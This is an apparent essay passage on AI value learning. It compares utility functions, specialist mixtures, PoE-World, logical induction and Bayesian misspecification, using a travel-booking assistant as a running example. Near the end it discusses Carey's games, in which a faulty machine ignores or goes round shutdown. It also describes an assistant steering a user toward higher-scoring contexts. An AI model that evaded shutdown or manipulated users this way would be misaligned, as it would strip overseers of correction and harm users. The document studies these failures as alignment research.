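Suppose the user has one free week and can either visit her elderly father or join an expedition that her friends have planned for years. She prefers neither option to the other, but she doesn't value them equally either. If she did, adding a €20 voucher to the visit would settle the choice, and it doesn't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. Its own example is a choice between a democracy where one risks poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom.

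No utility function can represent a preferential gap, because of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. A probability distribution over utility functions doesn't help, since an agent that will get no more information acts on their average. Suppose the assistant puts half its probability on functions that score the visit 5 points higher and half on functions that score the expedition 5 points higher. The two trips are level on average, so a voucher worth 0.1 of a point for one of them decides how she spends the week. If the assistant can ask questions first, it may keep asking which trip she really prefers, even though there is no answer.

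Spizzirri's (2026) main criticism of assistance games, in *The Specification Trap*, is that they can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one at all. The criticism draws on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for these values for a machine to discover.

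Spizzirri combines this with two other problems. One is David Hume's point that facts about what people do never by themselves establish what ought to be done. The other is that a capable system changes the world its designers had in mind when they wrote down its values. For example, designers might tell an assistant to get users' consent before it acts. Over time, users come to trust it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" could now mean explicit approval or a free choice, and the original instruction doesn't specify which.

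According to Spizzirri, the usual remedies for these problems undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices helps less if the choices reflect conflicts that can't be resolved, and keeping several objectives side by side helps less if their meanings shift. A system becomes trapped by these problems when its specification of values stops updating from the process it governs. Regular retraining isn't enough to prevent this, because the system still optimises a fixed target between rounds.

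Coherence doesn't require the user, or the assistant, to rank every option. The traditional objection is that rational agents must have complete preferences because gaps make them exploitable. Suppose the user has booked the visit to her father with the voucher. She swaps it for the expedition, then swaps the expedition for the visit without the voucher. She considers neither swap a change for the worse, yet she ends up €20 poorer. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work that turns this rule into a general defence of incomplete preferences.

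A stronger defence is that a utility function is an approximation, and often a good one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees that a single score can be adequate for a system with a narrow task, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. Its examples include travel planning, buying groceries and solving maths homework. The booking assistant is therefore a relatively easy case for the single objective, at least until a booking involves something like the week with her father.

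If one assistant handles many parts of a user's life and maximises the total of a separate reward for each context, it has an incentive to steer the user towards contexts where it scores higher. Suppose it can usually score 9 on work trips and 6 on family holidays. It then gains 3 points whenever it persuades the user to replace a holiday with a work trip. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that the assistant should instead rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts, and have no preference between sequences. The paper notes that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and that uncertainty about the utility function might also prevent such incentives.

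A system eventually has to act, however it represents conflicting values. Spizzirri uses this point against methods that keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse in every respect. To choose among the remaining options, the system must weight the objectives, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. The paper acknowledges that the same is true of the alternative Spizzirri favours, an "open specification" that keeps developing through contact with people. A system of this kind would settle conflicts case by case and could revise its decisions. Nobody has built one yet, and the paper leaves its design and testing to later work. Incommensurable values are therefore a reason not to treat any set of weights as a discovery about the user, but they don't show that several models would choose better than one.

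Petersen is more hopeful that the weights can be right or wrong. He tells a story about the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and taking a job at Harvard. Petersen invented the scores and weights below.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain sum | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
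| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The choice depends on the weights, and people agonise over choices like this. Petersen infers that they think one combination really would be better for them, and that this points to a further value, such as happiness, composed of the simpler ones. But people might also agonise because the stakes are high and they have no further reasons to decide by, as we would expect on Berlin's view. So the agonising is weak evidence for either view.

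### Whether a system can learn its final values

The remaining objection is that no system of any design can learn what it ultimately values. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen more than its knights. But it values the queen only as a means to winning, and sacrifices it when that wins the game. Winning is its final value, which it pursues for its own sake.

Petersen explains why learning a final value seems impossible. To learn, a system has to adjust itself in response to error, so a blow to the head that changes someone's goals doesn't count as learning. The system can only measure error against some standard. If it adjusts a supposedly final value to meet that standard, then meeting the standard was its final value all along. Versions of this argument go back to Aristotle and Hume.

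The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts the conclusion but denies that it matters. He imagines a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. As it learns about the person who wrote them, its guesses about the contents improve while its goal stays the same. It also has little reason to do harm in the meantime, because harm probably conflicts with the values in the envelope. Likewise, the booking assistant never learns a new final value and doesn't need to.

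Whoever specifies the envelope then has to say what makes a utility function the correct one, which the machine can't learn. Petersen answers that a goal can start out abstract and become more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to replace his goal of hoarding money with the goal of spreading good cheer, but he could equally have wanted happiness throughout and learned what it consists of. Petersen is content to call either process learning a final value.

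Petersen's agent decides how to fill in an abstract goal by looking for the most coherent overall set of beliefs and goals. He compares this to planning the seating at a wedding, where each pair of guests gets along well or badly and the planner looks for the arrangement that works best overall. The agent can revise any of its beliefs or goals. If it wants some grapes and believes they are out of reach, it may look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes, depending on which fits best with its other beliefs and goals.

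The regress still ends in a fixed, unlearnable goal, which Petersen says is maximal coherence. This concedes the original argument at a higher level. Coherence also isn't enough to make an agent friendly, since an agent could be perfectly coherent and devoted to paperclips. He therefore proposes to start the agent with many simple values that together point to a complex one. A machine rewarded only for seeing smiles might cover the world in tiny smiley faces, but one that also responds to laughter, sincere reports of happiness, a lack of coercion and certain brain scans might conclude that something underlies them all. Nobody knows the right mixture, though, and Petersen admits that with a very capable system there may be only one chance to get it right.

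His proposal also makes it easier for the agent to deceive itself. An agent that can fit its goals to its beliefs may decide that it never wanted something it couldn't get, and an assistant may decide that its user never minded arriving late. Dewey's value learner has no incentive to do this if it updates correctly, but an agent that seeks coherence between its goals and beliefs may have one.

### What a larger vocabulary would fix

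Suppose the assistant could invent new hypotheses about its user but still aimed to maximise her utility. If neither "fast" nor "cheap" predicted her recent bookings well, it might add "wants low emissions". This ability would answer most of Ngo's objection, which is mainly about a fixed vocabulary. It would also answer much of the complaint about the eight-year-old's spaceships, since the new hypotheses could describe how tastes develop.

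Adding new hypotheses wouldn't help with preferential gaps, because as long as each one is a utility function, their average still ranks every pair of trips. It also wouldn't remove the danger of extreme choices, which arises whenever a powerful system optimises hard enough for a single score that omits something. Both objections apply to single objectives in general, though preferential gaps matter less in narrow tasks and extreme choices matter less for weak systems.

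The puzzle about final values also applies to a collection of models that gain influence by predicting well, because the standard of good prediction does not come from any of the models. The puzzle is therefore no reason to prefer several models to one.

Spizzirri names the two things that stay fixed in the booking assistant. Objective closure means that the target of optimisation doesn't change in response to the system's own operation, and conceptual closure means that the system can't revise the categories it uses to interpret values. Spizzirri defines a closed system as one with both and an open system as one with neither. An assistant with a fixed objective and a growing set of categories fits neither definition, yet defenders of a single objective need this design most, and Bayes' rule alone can't add the new categories.

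## Many partial models that gain influence by predicting well

When the booking assistant's user began to care about emissions, the assistant's two utility functions could not represent the change. If the assistant had kept a collection of partial models, its designers could have added one about emissions and left the others alone. The new model would make predictions only about trips with a cleaner option, and would gain influence if those predictions were accurate. Supporters of collections think that most useful knowledge comes in pieces like this, and several algorithms can combine the pieces.

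### Grading models by how true they are

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo objects that Bayesians assign credences to propositions, which must be exactly true or exactly false. Few everyday claims are so clear-cut. The claim that there is a grocery shop 500 metres away is probably true as an approximation and false to the nearest metre. "There is water in the fridge" is true if it refers to the water in an aubergine's cells, but a thirsty person would take it to mean water they can drink.

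Ngo proposes grading whole models by how well they fit the world. Giving each claim its own truth value between 0 and 1 doesn't work, because a valid inference from mostly true claims can reach a false conclusion. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which would rule out mountains. On Ngo's approach, the claim about distances is simply true within the spherical model, and only the model's fit to the Earth is graded. Newton's mechanics is then closer to the truth than Aristotle's but further from it than general relativity. A Bayesian who asks only which theory is exactly true should give all three a credence near zero, since even general relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics.

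John Wentworth, the commenter who defended the Bayesian framework, thinks degrees of truth are the wrong tool even for Ngo's own examples. In the shop example, the listener needs to know how many metres off the claim is. The claim about the fridge has several possible meanings, and the listener has to work out which one the speaker intended. A Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as a hidden variable and use the context as evidence about it. For example, when the user asks for a "quick" trip, the assistant might assign a probability of 0.7 to "quick from door to door" and 0.3 to "little time in the air", then update when she complains about a long transfer to the airport.

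Ngo replies that there is often no fact about what the speaker meant. For example, a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people who had engineered themselves into a new species would count as human. Wentworth answers that a hidden variable can stay uncertain even for someone who knows the complete physical state of the world. In the standard model of an ideal gas, for instance, the speeds of all the particles determine the temperature very closely but never exactly. Ngo has since objected that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. If a credence of 0.8 in "the Earth is a sphere" expressed how well the word "sphere" fits, then the claim that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its center would also need a credence of at least 0.8, because being a sphere implies it. Yet that claim is plainly false.

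Wentworth's approach seems able to handle this example. The distance from the Earth's centre to its surface varies by less than 1%, so both claims are true to within 1% and neither is exactly true. The approximate versions don't imply that the Earth has no mountains. But the approach works only if someone has already built a model with the right variables.

Ngo can't define a degree of truth. The philosopher Karl Popper tried and failed. Machine learning researchers use a model's average error, but that depends on the cases they test it on. One way round this problem is to compare models only on the cases they cover.

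### Specialists that may abstain

Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, developed algorithms for combining the predictions of specialists, which are models that can abstain. A specialist is awake when it makes a prediction and asleep when it abstains. The algorithms don't require Avrim Blum's earlier assumption that some specialists never make a mistake and that at least one of these is always awake.

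Their simplest algorithm, SBayes, adapts Bayes' rule:

1. Each awake specialist gives a probability to the possible outcomes.
2. The algorithm predicts the average of these probabilities, using the specialists' current weights.
3. When the outcome is known, the algorithm multiplies each awake specialist's weight by the probability that specialist gave to the outcome, and divides it by the probability that the average gave.
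4. Sleeping specialists keep their weights.

Suppose the booking assistant has three equally weighted specialists. One covers trips with the user's children, one covers journeys of more than five hours and one covers work trips. The user plans a long trip with her children and chooses the cheap option.

| Specialist | Weight before | Probability of "cheap" | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trips | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
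| Long journeys | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Work trips | 0.33 | asleep | 0.33 |

The joint prediction is 0.5, halfway between the two awake specialists. The family specialist's weight is therefore multiplied by 0.8/0.5 and the long-journey specialist's by 0.2/0.5. Together they still hold two thirds of the total, so the weight of the work specialist, which made no prediction about this trip, stays the same. A second cheap choice on a similar trip would raise the family specialist's weight to 0.63 and leave the long-journey specialist with 0.04.

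The algorithm comes with a guarantee about log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 1 that turns out right has a loss of 0, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a forecast that gave the outcome only 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Over many rounds, a specialist's weight changes by the product of all the factors in step 3. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of differences in loss:

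ln(final weight / initial weight) = mixture's total loss − specialist's total loss

Both totals cover only the rounds in which the specialist was awake. Since no weight can exceed 1, the left side is at most ln(1/initial weight), and therefore:

mixture's total loss − specialist's total loss ≤ ln(1/initial weight)

With three equal weights, the limit is ln 3, or 1.10. On the trip with the children, the mixture lost 0.69 and the family specialist lost 0.22, which uses up 0.47 of the 1.10. After 100 family trips, the mixture's average loss per trip can be at most 0.011 higher than the family specialist's. The limit grows slowly with the number of specialists, reaching only 13.8 with a million equal weights. The guarantee holds however the outcomes arise, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes, the forecasts and which specialists are awake.

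Freund and colleagues' full theorem also covers teams of specialists. Suppose every trip is either a family trip or a work trip. An assistant that knew from the start to trust the family specialist on family trips and the work specialist on work trips would do better than SBayes by at most 0.81 in total over all the trips. (The two specialists' weights start with a product of 1/9, and because they add up to at most 1, their product can't exceed 1/4, so the limit is ln(9/4).) SBayes therefore does nearly as well as a complete hypothesis about the user made by combining the two specialists, even though neither is complete on its own.

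Newspaper articles draw on a vocabulary of around 100,000 words, most of them relevant to only a few topics. William Cohen and Yoram Singer used one of these algorithms to sort texts into categories, with specialists that make predictions only when a certain word or combination of words appears. Freund and colleagues also use specialists to track which model is best as this changes over time. Their method works without setting the number of changes in advance, so for a user whose tastes develop, it is a better fit than a fixed hidden parameter.

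The algorithm does not need the predictions a sleeping specialist would have made. Its designers can therefore reserve weight for models that nobody has thought of yet, for example by giving 1/2 to the first model, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third and 1/(k(k+1)) to the kth. These weights never total more than 1, however many models are added. If the emissions model is the tenth to join, it starts with a weight of 1/110, and from then on the mixture trails it by at most 4.7 on the trips that model covers. This removes part of the difficulty with a fixed list of hypotheses, although someone still has to think of each new model.

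SBayes is equivalent to Bayes' rule if we give each sleeping specialist the same forecast as the whole mixture. Every specialist then makes a prediction about every trip, and ordinary Bayesian updating produces exactly the weights in the table. But this turns the work specialist into a strange hypothesis. Its forecast for family trips is whatever the other specialists predict, which isn't a claim about the user that could be true or false. Freund and colleagues treat the weights as numbers that the algorithm uses and give them no probabilistic meaning.

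The weights are also a poor guide to how well a specialist predicts in absolute terms. If only one specialist is awake, its forecast is the mixture's forecast, so its weight stays the same however badly it predicts. An assistant with a single model of boat trips would keep using it after any number of mistakes. A specialist can lose influence only to others that cover the same cases, and if all of them are bad, the mixture can be just as bad without violating the guarantee.

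### Multiplying forecasts instead of averaging them

An average of several forecasts is never more confident than the most confident of them. This is a drawback when the forecasts are based on separate evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose one model uses only the price and gives a probability of 0.8 that the user will accept a certain train, and another uses only the departure time and gives 0.6. Their equally weighted average is 0.7, which is lower than the first model's forecast even though both models predict that the user will accept.

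A product of experts multiplies the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales them to add up to 1:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86

Multiplying odds of 4:1 and 1.5:1 gives 6:1, as with two independent pieces of evidence under Bayes' rule. A model with no information about the train can assign each outcome a probability of 0.5, which leaves the combined odds unchanged, but averaging it in would pull the result towards 0.5.

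Multiplying the models' probabilities produces overconfidence when the models share evidence. If two models both give 0.8 because they learned from the same flight, their normalised product is 0.94, although there is no more evidence than before. A weighted product can correct this by raising each probability to a power before multiplying. Powers of one half bring the result back to 0.8, and a power of zero removes a model's influence.

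Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used this idea to build a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next in an environment. Their world model consists of many short programs, each of which describes one regularity in a video game. One program might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The combined prediction is

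p(next | history) ∝ Π_i p_i(next | history)^θ_i

where p_i is the forecast of program i and θ_i is its weight. The system learns in a loop:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) looks at a few moments of recorded play, suggests causes for what changed and turns each suggestion into a short Python program.
2. The system turns each program into a forecast. If the program sets an object's speed, most of the probability goes to that speed, with a little left for the alternatives so that no program has an absolute veto. Everything the program doesn't mention gets a uniform distribution.
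3. An optimiser chooses all the weights together to make the recorded play as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
4. The system deletes programs with weights below 0.01, and repeats the process when it has more play to learn from.

The language model therefore provides new hypotheses, which neither Bayes' rule nor SBayes does. Adding a hypothesis takes little work because each program reads the whole history of play. If the programs instead shared a summary of the current situation, adding a variable such as "how long the player has been falling" would change the input to all of them, and the system might have to rewrite the program that predicts when the player dies.

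Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games. Pong is a simple form of table tennis that ends at 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room of ladders and skulls to reach a key, which takes at least 100 actions. The system learned first from fewer than 1,000 frames of demonstration play, then from at most 3,000 steps of its own play. The demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge never reached the key. The researchers also made a new version of each game by rearranging familiar objects, and gave the system no demonstrations of these versions. The scores below are averages.

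| | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder (one large program) | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
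| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

WorldCoder is the most useful comparison because it also uses a language model to write code, and the researchers gave it the same planner and $20 budget. But WorldCoder writes a single program for the whole game. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly around the map and included bullets, which the real game doesn't have. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines. On random frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the whole next frame correctly 31% of the time, against 10% for WorldCoder. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that WorldCoder keeps its errors because it has no way to reduce the weight of one faulty part.

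These results support the idea that many small models are easier to learn than one large one, at least from little data. The size of the advantage is less certain. PoE-World also had ten separate modules for proposing programs, each suited to a different kind of event, and these may explain some of the difference. It still lost at Pong, where reinforcement learning overtook it after more than a million steps. The scores of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge look more reliable than they are, because the planner had three tries with each world model. The planner reached the key in 5 of 9 tries on the original map and 4 of 9 on the new one. The system also needed a list of the objects on the screen, which came from software that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game.

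Giving models influence according to how well they predict is risky, because models with similar predictive records can differ greatly in how useful they are for choosing actions. One experiment by Piriyakulkij and colleagues shows this. Besides the weighted programs, PoE-World learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes, for example by requiring the player's feet to line up with the top of a conveyor belt. Without these constraints, its prediction accuracy in Montezuma's Revenge fell only from 31% to 30%, but the planner's successes fell from 5 in 9 to 2 in 9. The researchers think that the constraints make bad predictions just good enough for long plans.

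PoE-World also shows that the two views of value learning overlap. Its programs are partial models, but the product of their predictions gives a probability to every possible next frame, as a complete hypothesis does. The planner then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward, using a reward function the researchers supplied. An assistant could likewise use a collection of partial models to predict its user and still maximise a single objective. PoE-World is evidence for learning facts in pieces, but it offers no direct evidence about whether values should also be represented that way.

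### Logical induction

SBayes and PoE-World both learn from new observations. People also change their minds by thinking, as Einstein did about Mercury's orbit, but standard probability theory doesn't account for this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) allows a reasoner to be unsure of such facts by treating its credences as market prices.

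In this market, each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the price is 75 cents on a given day, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 0.75 that day. A slow process of deduction, such as mathematicians adding proofs to a database, settles some of the sentences. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on past and present prices. A trader can use very little knowledge. For example, it might trade only in sentences of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", using the rule that such a sentence is true when the number of ones is even.

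A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 10. Before the proof, the trader could not have lost as much as $5. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and it gains another 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If mathematicians prove "A or B" without proving either part, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

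A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. This is a weaker requirement than the one in the betting argument for Bayesianism, which rules out every bet that guarantees a loss, including those that would take impossibly long to find. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, states the main theorem that for every process of deduction, there is a logical inductor that a computer can calculate.

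The proof relies on a rule that traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, it must do neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm includes more traders from a list of all efficient traders. It combines their orders into those of a single "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader has no profitable trade. The rule also makes it possible to find a stable price for sentences such as "this sentence is true only if its price is below 50 cents".

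Many properties of good reasoning follow from the absence of exploitation. For instance, prices have to settle down, because a trader could make unlimited money from a share that kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If an efficient program can recognise a pattern in which sentences are true, the prices come to reflect that pattern, often long before anyone proves the individual sentences. A trader that predicts well on only one narrow subject can therefore correct the whole system's beliefs about it.

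Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it doesn't make decisions. A version that learned human values would also need a way to settle the bets.

### Traders as scientific theories

Ngo at first dismissed logical induction because it assigns credences to propositions. He changed his mind in *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, where he argues that the traders resemble scientific theories and their wealth resembles a degree of truth. Scientists haven't yet thought of most theories, just as the market hasn't yet included most traders. A theory can concentrate on a few surprising predictions and ignore everything else. Several theories can also do well at once, so they don't have to compete for a total probability of 1. The same is true of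 the family specialist and the work specialist.

He finds four things missing from this account of science. The first is credit for explaining old evidence, since traders earn money only by predicting new evidence. A trader based on general relativity that joined the market in 1915 would have earned nothing from Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, gives old and new evidence equal weight. Scientists give a theory some credit for explaining known facts, but less than for a successful prediction, because its inventor may have designed it to fit those facts. The booking assistant would face the same problem if its designers wrote the emissions model after looking at the user's recent bookings. Giving a late trader credit for old evidence is hard because its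 trades would have changed past prices, so the designers might have to rerun the whole market.

Traders also don't need a model of anything. A program that detects "A or B" selling for less than A alone can profit from the difference without estimating the probability of either. Ngo expects that the largest profits will eventually go to traders with real insight into the world, and would like a proof of this.

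Another gap is that scientists improve their theories, while the market only adds new traders. When scientists remove a mistaken part from a theory, it can keep most of the credit for its earlier successes. If the long-journey specialist were wrong only about overnight trains, starting again with an untested replacement would be wasteful. Ngo suggests that traders might donate money to each other or invest in each other, which would let a new trader inherit part of its predecessor's record. He admits this would make their strategies much more complicated.

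The last difficulty is that wealth, unlike truth, is limited. If the money behind a mostly true theory is split among ten slightly different versions, each version is still mostly true but has only a tenth of the money. A trader also earns most by being right when the others are wrong, so a contrarian that is right about one neglected subject could become richer than a trader that agrees with the market about nearly everything and is more accurate overall. Ngo considers grouping similar traders and measuring the truth of each group, but the groups would have the same problem.

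A commenter on the essay objects that wealth in Ngo's account depends partly on how Garrabrant and colleagues built their algorithm. The algorithm limits how much each trader can lose, but the proof works for any computable list of traders, regardless of which trader gets which share of the budget. Two logical inductors could therefore give the same trader very different amounts of influence and both satisfy the criterion. The algorithm also keeps calculating every trader's orders each day, however badly that trader has done. The theorem still holds, but the objection weakens the reading of wealth as a measure of how well a model has predicted. The commenter thinks Ngo's description better fits a design in which hypotheses bid for control of decisions and the algorithm stops running those that have gone broke.

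## When the true values match none of the hypotheses

The booking assistant's user now cares about emissions, but the assistant still has only two hypotheses about her, "fast" and "cheap". Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the truth matches none of the learner's hypotheses. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the assumptions behind Bayesian updating almost never hold in practice. Defenders of a single objective usually treat misspecification as a fault in the prior that designers can repair. Critics think that anyone learning about values will normally face it, and that a learner needs a structure that allows for it.

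### A million to one in favour of a bad hypothesis

Suppose the assistant watches the user make 100 choices, each between a faster option and a cheaper one. She always takes the cleaner of the two, which turns out to be the faster one 55 times and the cheaper one 45 times. As before, each fast-looking choice multiplies the odds on "fast" by four and each cheap-looking choice divides them by four. Starting from even odds, the assistant ends with

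4^55 / 4^45 = 4^10 = 1,048,576

The system now gives "fast", the hypothesis that she wants fast travel, a probability of about 99.9999%. If "fast" were true, each of her 100 choices would have a 0.8 chance of looking fast, so the expected number of fast-looking choices would be 80. She made 55, and the chance of seeing 55 or fewer would be about one in 70 million. The probability of "fast" is still high because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and her choices are a million times less likely under "cheap".

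Log loss, the measure used earlier for specialists, measures how bad the winner is. The assistant doesn't have the forecasts in the last three rows below.

| Forecast for each choice | Total log loss over 100 choices |
|---|---|
| "Cheap": 20% for the faster option | 98.6 |
| "Fast": 80% for the faster option | 84.7 |
| 50% for each option | 69.3 |
| 55% for the faster option | 68.8 |
| 90% for the cleaner option | 10.5 |

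Tossing a coin would have predicted the user better than the hypothesis the assistant is almost certain of.

The result is general. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to a hypothesis is the average extra log loss per observation that the hypothesis incurs compared with the true probabilities. If g gives the true probabilities and p the hypothesis's, it is

KL(g, p) = Σ g(x) · ln(g(x) / p(x))

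In this example, the divergence from the truth is 0.16 for "fast" and 0.30 for "cheap". *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the result for a finite list of hypotheses. If every hypothesis has a positive prior and a finite divergence, and one is closer to the truth than all the others, its posterior probability approaches 1.

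More data therefore makes the assistant more confident in a wrong hypothesis. After 200 choices in the same proportions, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of "fast". Jewson contrasts this with a bad prior, whose influence fades with more observations.

A hypothesis can also win by luck. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a case in which a Bayesian can become strongly convinced of one of two hypotheses that are equally far from the truth. If the cleaner option were equally likely to be the faster or the cheaper one, "fast" and "cheap" would be equally far from the truth, but after 100 choices there would still be a 76% chance that the odds favoured one of them by at least 256 to 1.

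The hypothesis with the lowest divergence predicts best, but it may not be the best guide to action. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the closest parameter may be neither meaningful nor desirable. At odds of a million to one, the flight has an expected utility of almost 10, so the assistant keeps booking the trip with the highest emissions. It also has much less reason to ask the user. In the off-switch game with equal gains and losses, it would now let her decide only if it thought she made fewer than one mistake in a million.

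### Carey's games

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used small games to examine how an error of this kind affects an assistance game. A human knows a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She recommends actions to a machine, which decides whether to follow them. A gamble is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1.

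The machine has the right formula in 90% of games. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes its formula for the gamble 2 + 52θ. The machine's model doesn't allow for such an error. This formula gives the gamble a value of 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the machine never chooses the safe action, whatever the recommendation or its belief about θ.

In 5% of games, θ is 1 and the formula is faulty, and the human loses 50 each time, which lowers the average by 2.5. With good play she earns 2 in the half of games where θ is 0, and 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the formula is right. The average is then 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, and no strategy can raise it above zero. Carey then tried several ways of adding an off switch.

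| Change to the game | What the faulty machine does | Best result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown becomes available after the gamble starts | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Programmers hard-code obedience to the order | Shuts down | 1.45 |
| The same, but the machine can avoid the place where shutdown works | Goes round it | Negative |
| Shutting down earns the machine a large reward | Shuts down, as does a sound machine | 0 |
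| Shutting down pays as much as continuing, and going round costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but going round gains a little | Goes round it | Negative |

With hard-coded obedience, the human still earns 2 when θ is 0, and 1 when θ is 1 and the formula is right. In the remaining 5% of games, she shuts the faulty machine down and gets 0 instead of losing 50, so she averages 1.45. Carey gives a simpler strategy that earns 0.9: the human always recommends the safe action and shuts down any machine that gambles anyway.

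Carey chose the 10% and the −50, so the games don't show how often such failures would happen. The theorem about the off switch doesn't apply here because it assumes that the machine has the correct posterior. A machine with the wrong formula has the wrong posterior, and further evidence about θ can't correct it.

A Bayesian can reasonably reply that one extra hypothesis and one order would be enough to fix the problem in this particular game. Suppose the designers tell the machine that its formula may contain a sign error. With the flipped formula, the human would always recommend the gamble, so a recommendation of the safe action rules the flipped formula out. Carey answers that designers would then need to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. They would have to use approximations,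 choose them with great foresight and implement them without bugs.

Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. He thinks an assistance game could include one. His games are therefore an argument against relying on the posterior alone, and don't particularly support using a collection of models.

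### Repairs within the Bayesian framework

Designers can widen the prior, for example by adding the hypothesis that the user wants speed on a random 7/12 of her trips and low prices on the rest. This predicts 55% fast-looking choices, which matches the data exactly. It also gives the flight an expected utility of 5.8, the coach 4.2 and the train 7, so the assistant books the train. But then a budget airline opens a route that would score 8 both for someone who wants speed and for someone who wants low prices, and the assistant books it every time. The hypothesis still fits her past choices, but the assistant has learned only how often she takes the faster option, not her reasons for taking it.

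Mixtures like this do have a statistical benefit. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports that, in general, a misspecified learner settles on its best hypothesis as quickly as a correctly specified one only if its set of hypotheses contains all mixtures of its members. Jewson also recommends more flexible models, but warns that they can require a lot of computation and be hard to interpret, and that even very complex models may be misspecified.

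Another repair, the tempered posterior, slows the assistant's learning by raising each likelihood to a power w below 1. With w = 0.1, the odds after 100 choices are 4^1, or 4 to 1, which seems much more sensible than a million to one. But after 1,000 choices in the same proportions, they reach a million to one again. Tempering reduces overconfidence without changing which hypothesis the assistant converges on. Jewson describes methods that do change this by replacing log loss with a different measure of fit, such as one that gives less weight to outliers. These methods can lead to a better choice between "fast" and "cheap", but they don't add any new hypotheses.

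An explicit "none of these" hypothesis is more promising. Suppose it assigns 50% probability to every choice and starts with a prior of 0.001. It overtakes "fast" after about 40 choices in the usual proportions, and after 100 it leads by about 9,600 to 1. The assistant can then infer that something is wrong, but not what. Since "none of these" has no utility function, the assistant can't use it to rank trips, so it should ask the user or leave the decision to her.

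This warning works only when the available hypotheses all predict worse than a coin flip. Suppose the cleaner option had also been the faster one in 75 of the 100 choices. "Fast" would then have a total log loss of 57, against 69 for "none of these", and the assistant would confidently conclude that the user wants speed. Even if she cared only about emissions, the assistant would get no warning as long as the cleaner option was also the faster one at least about two thirds of the time.

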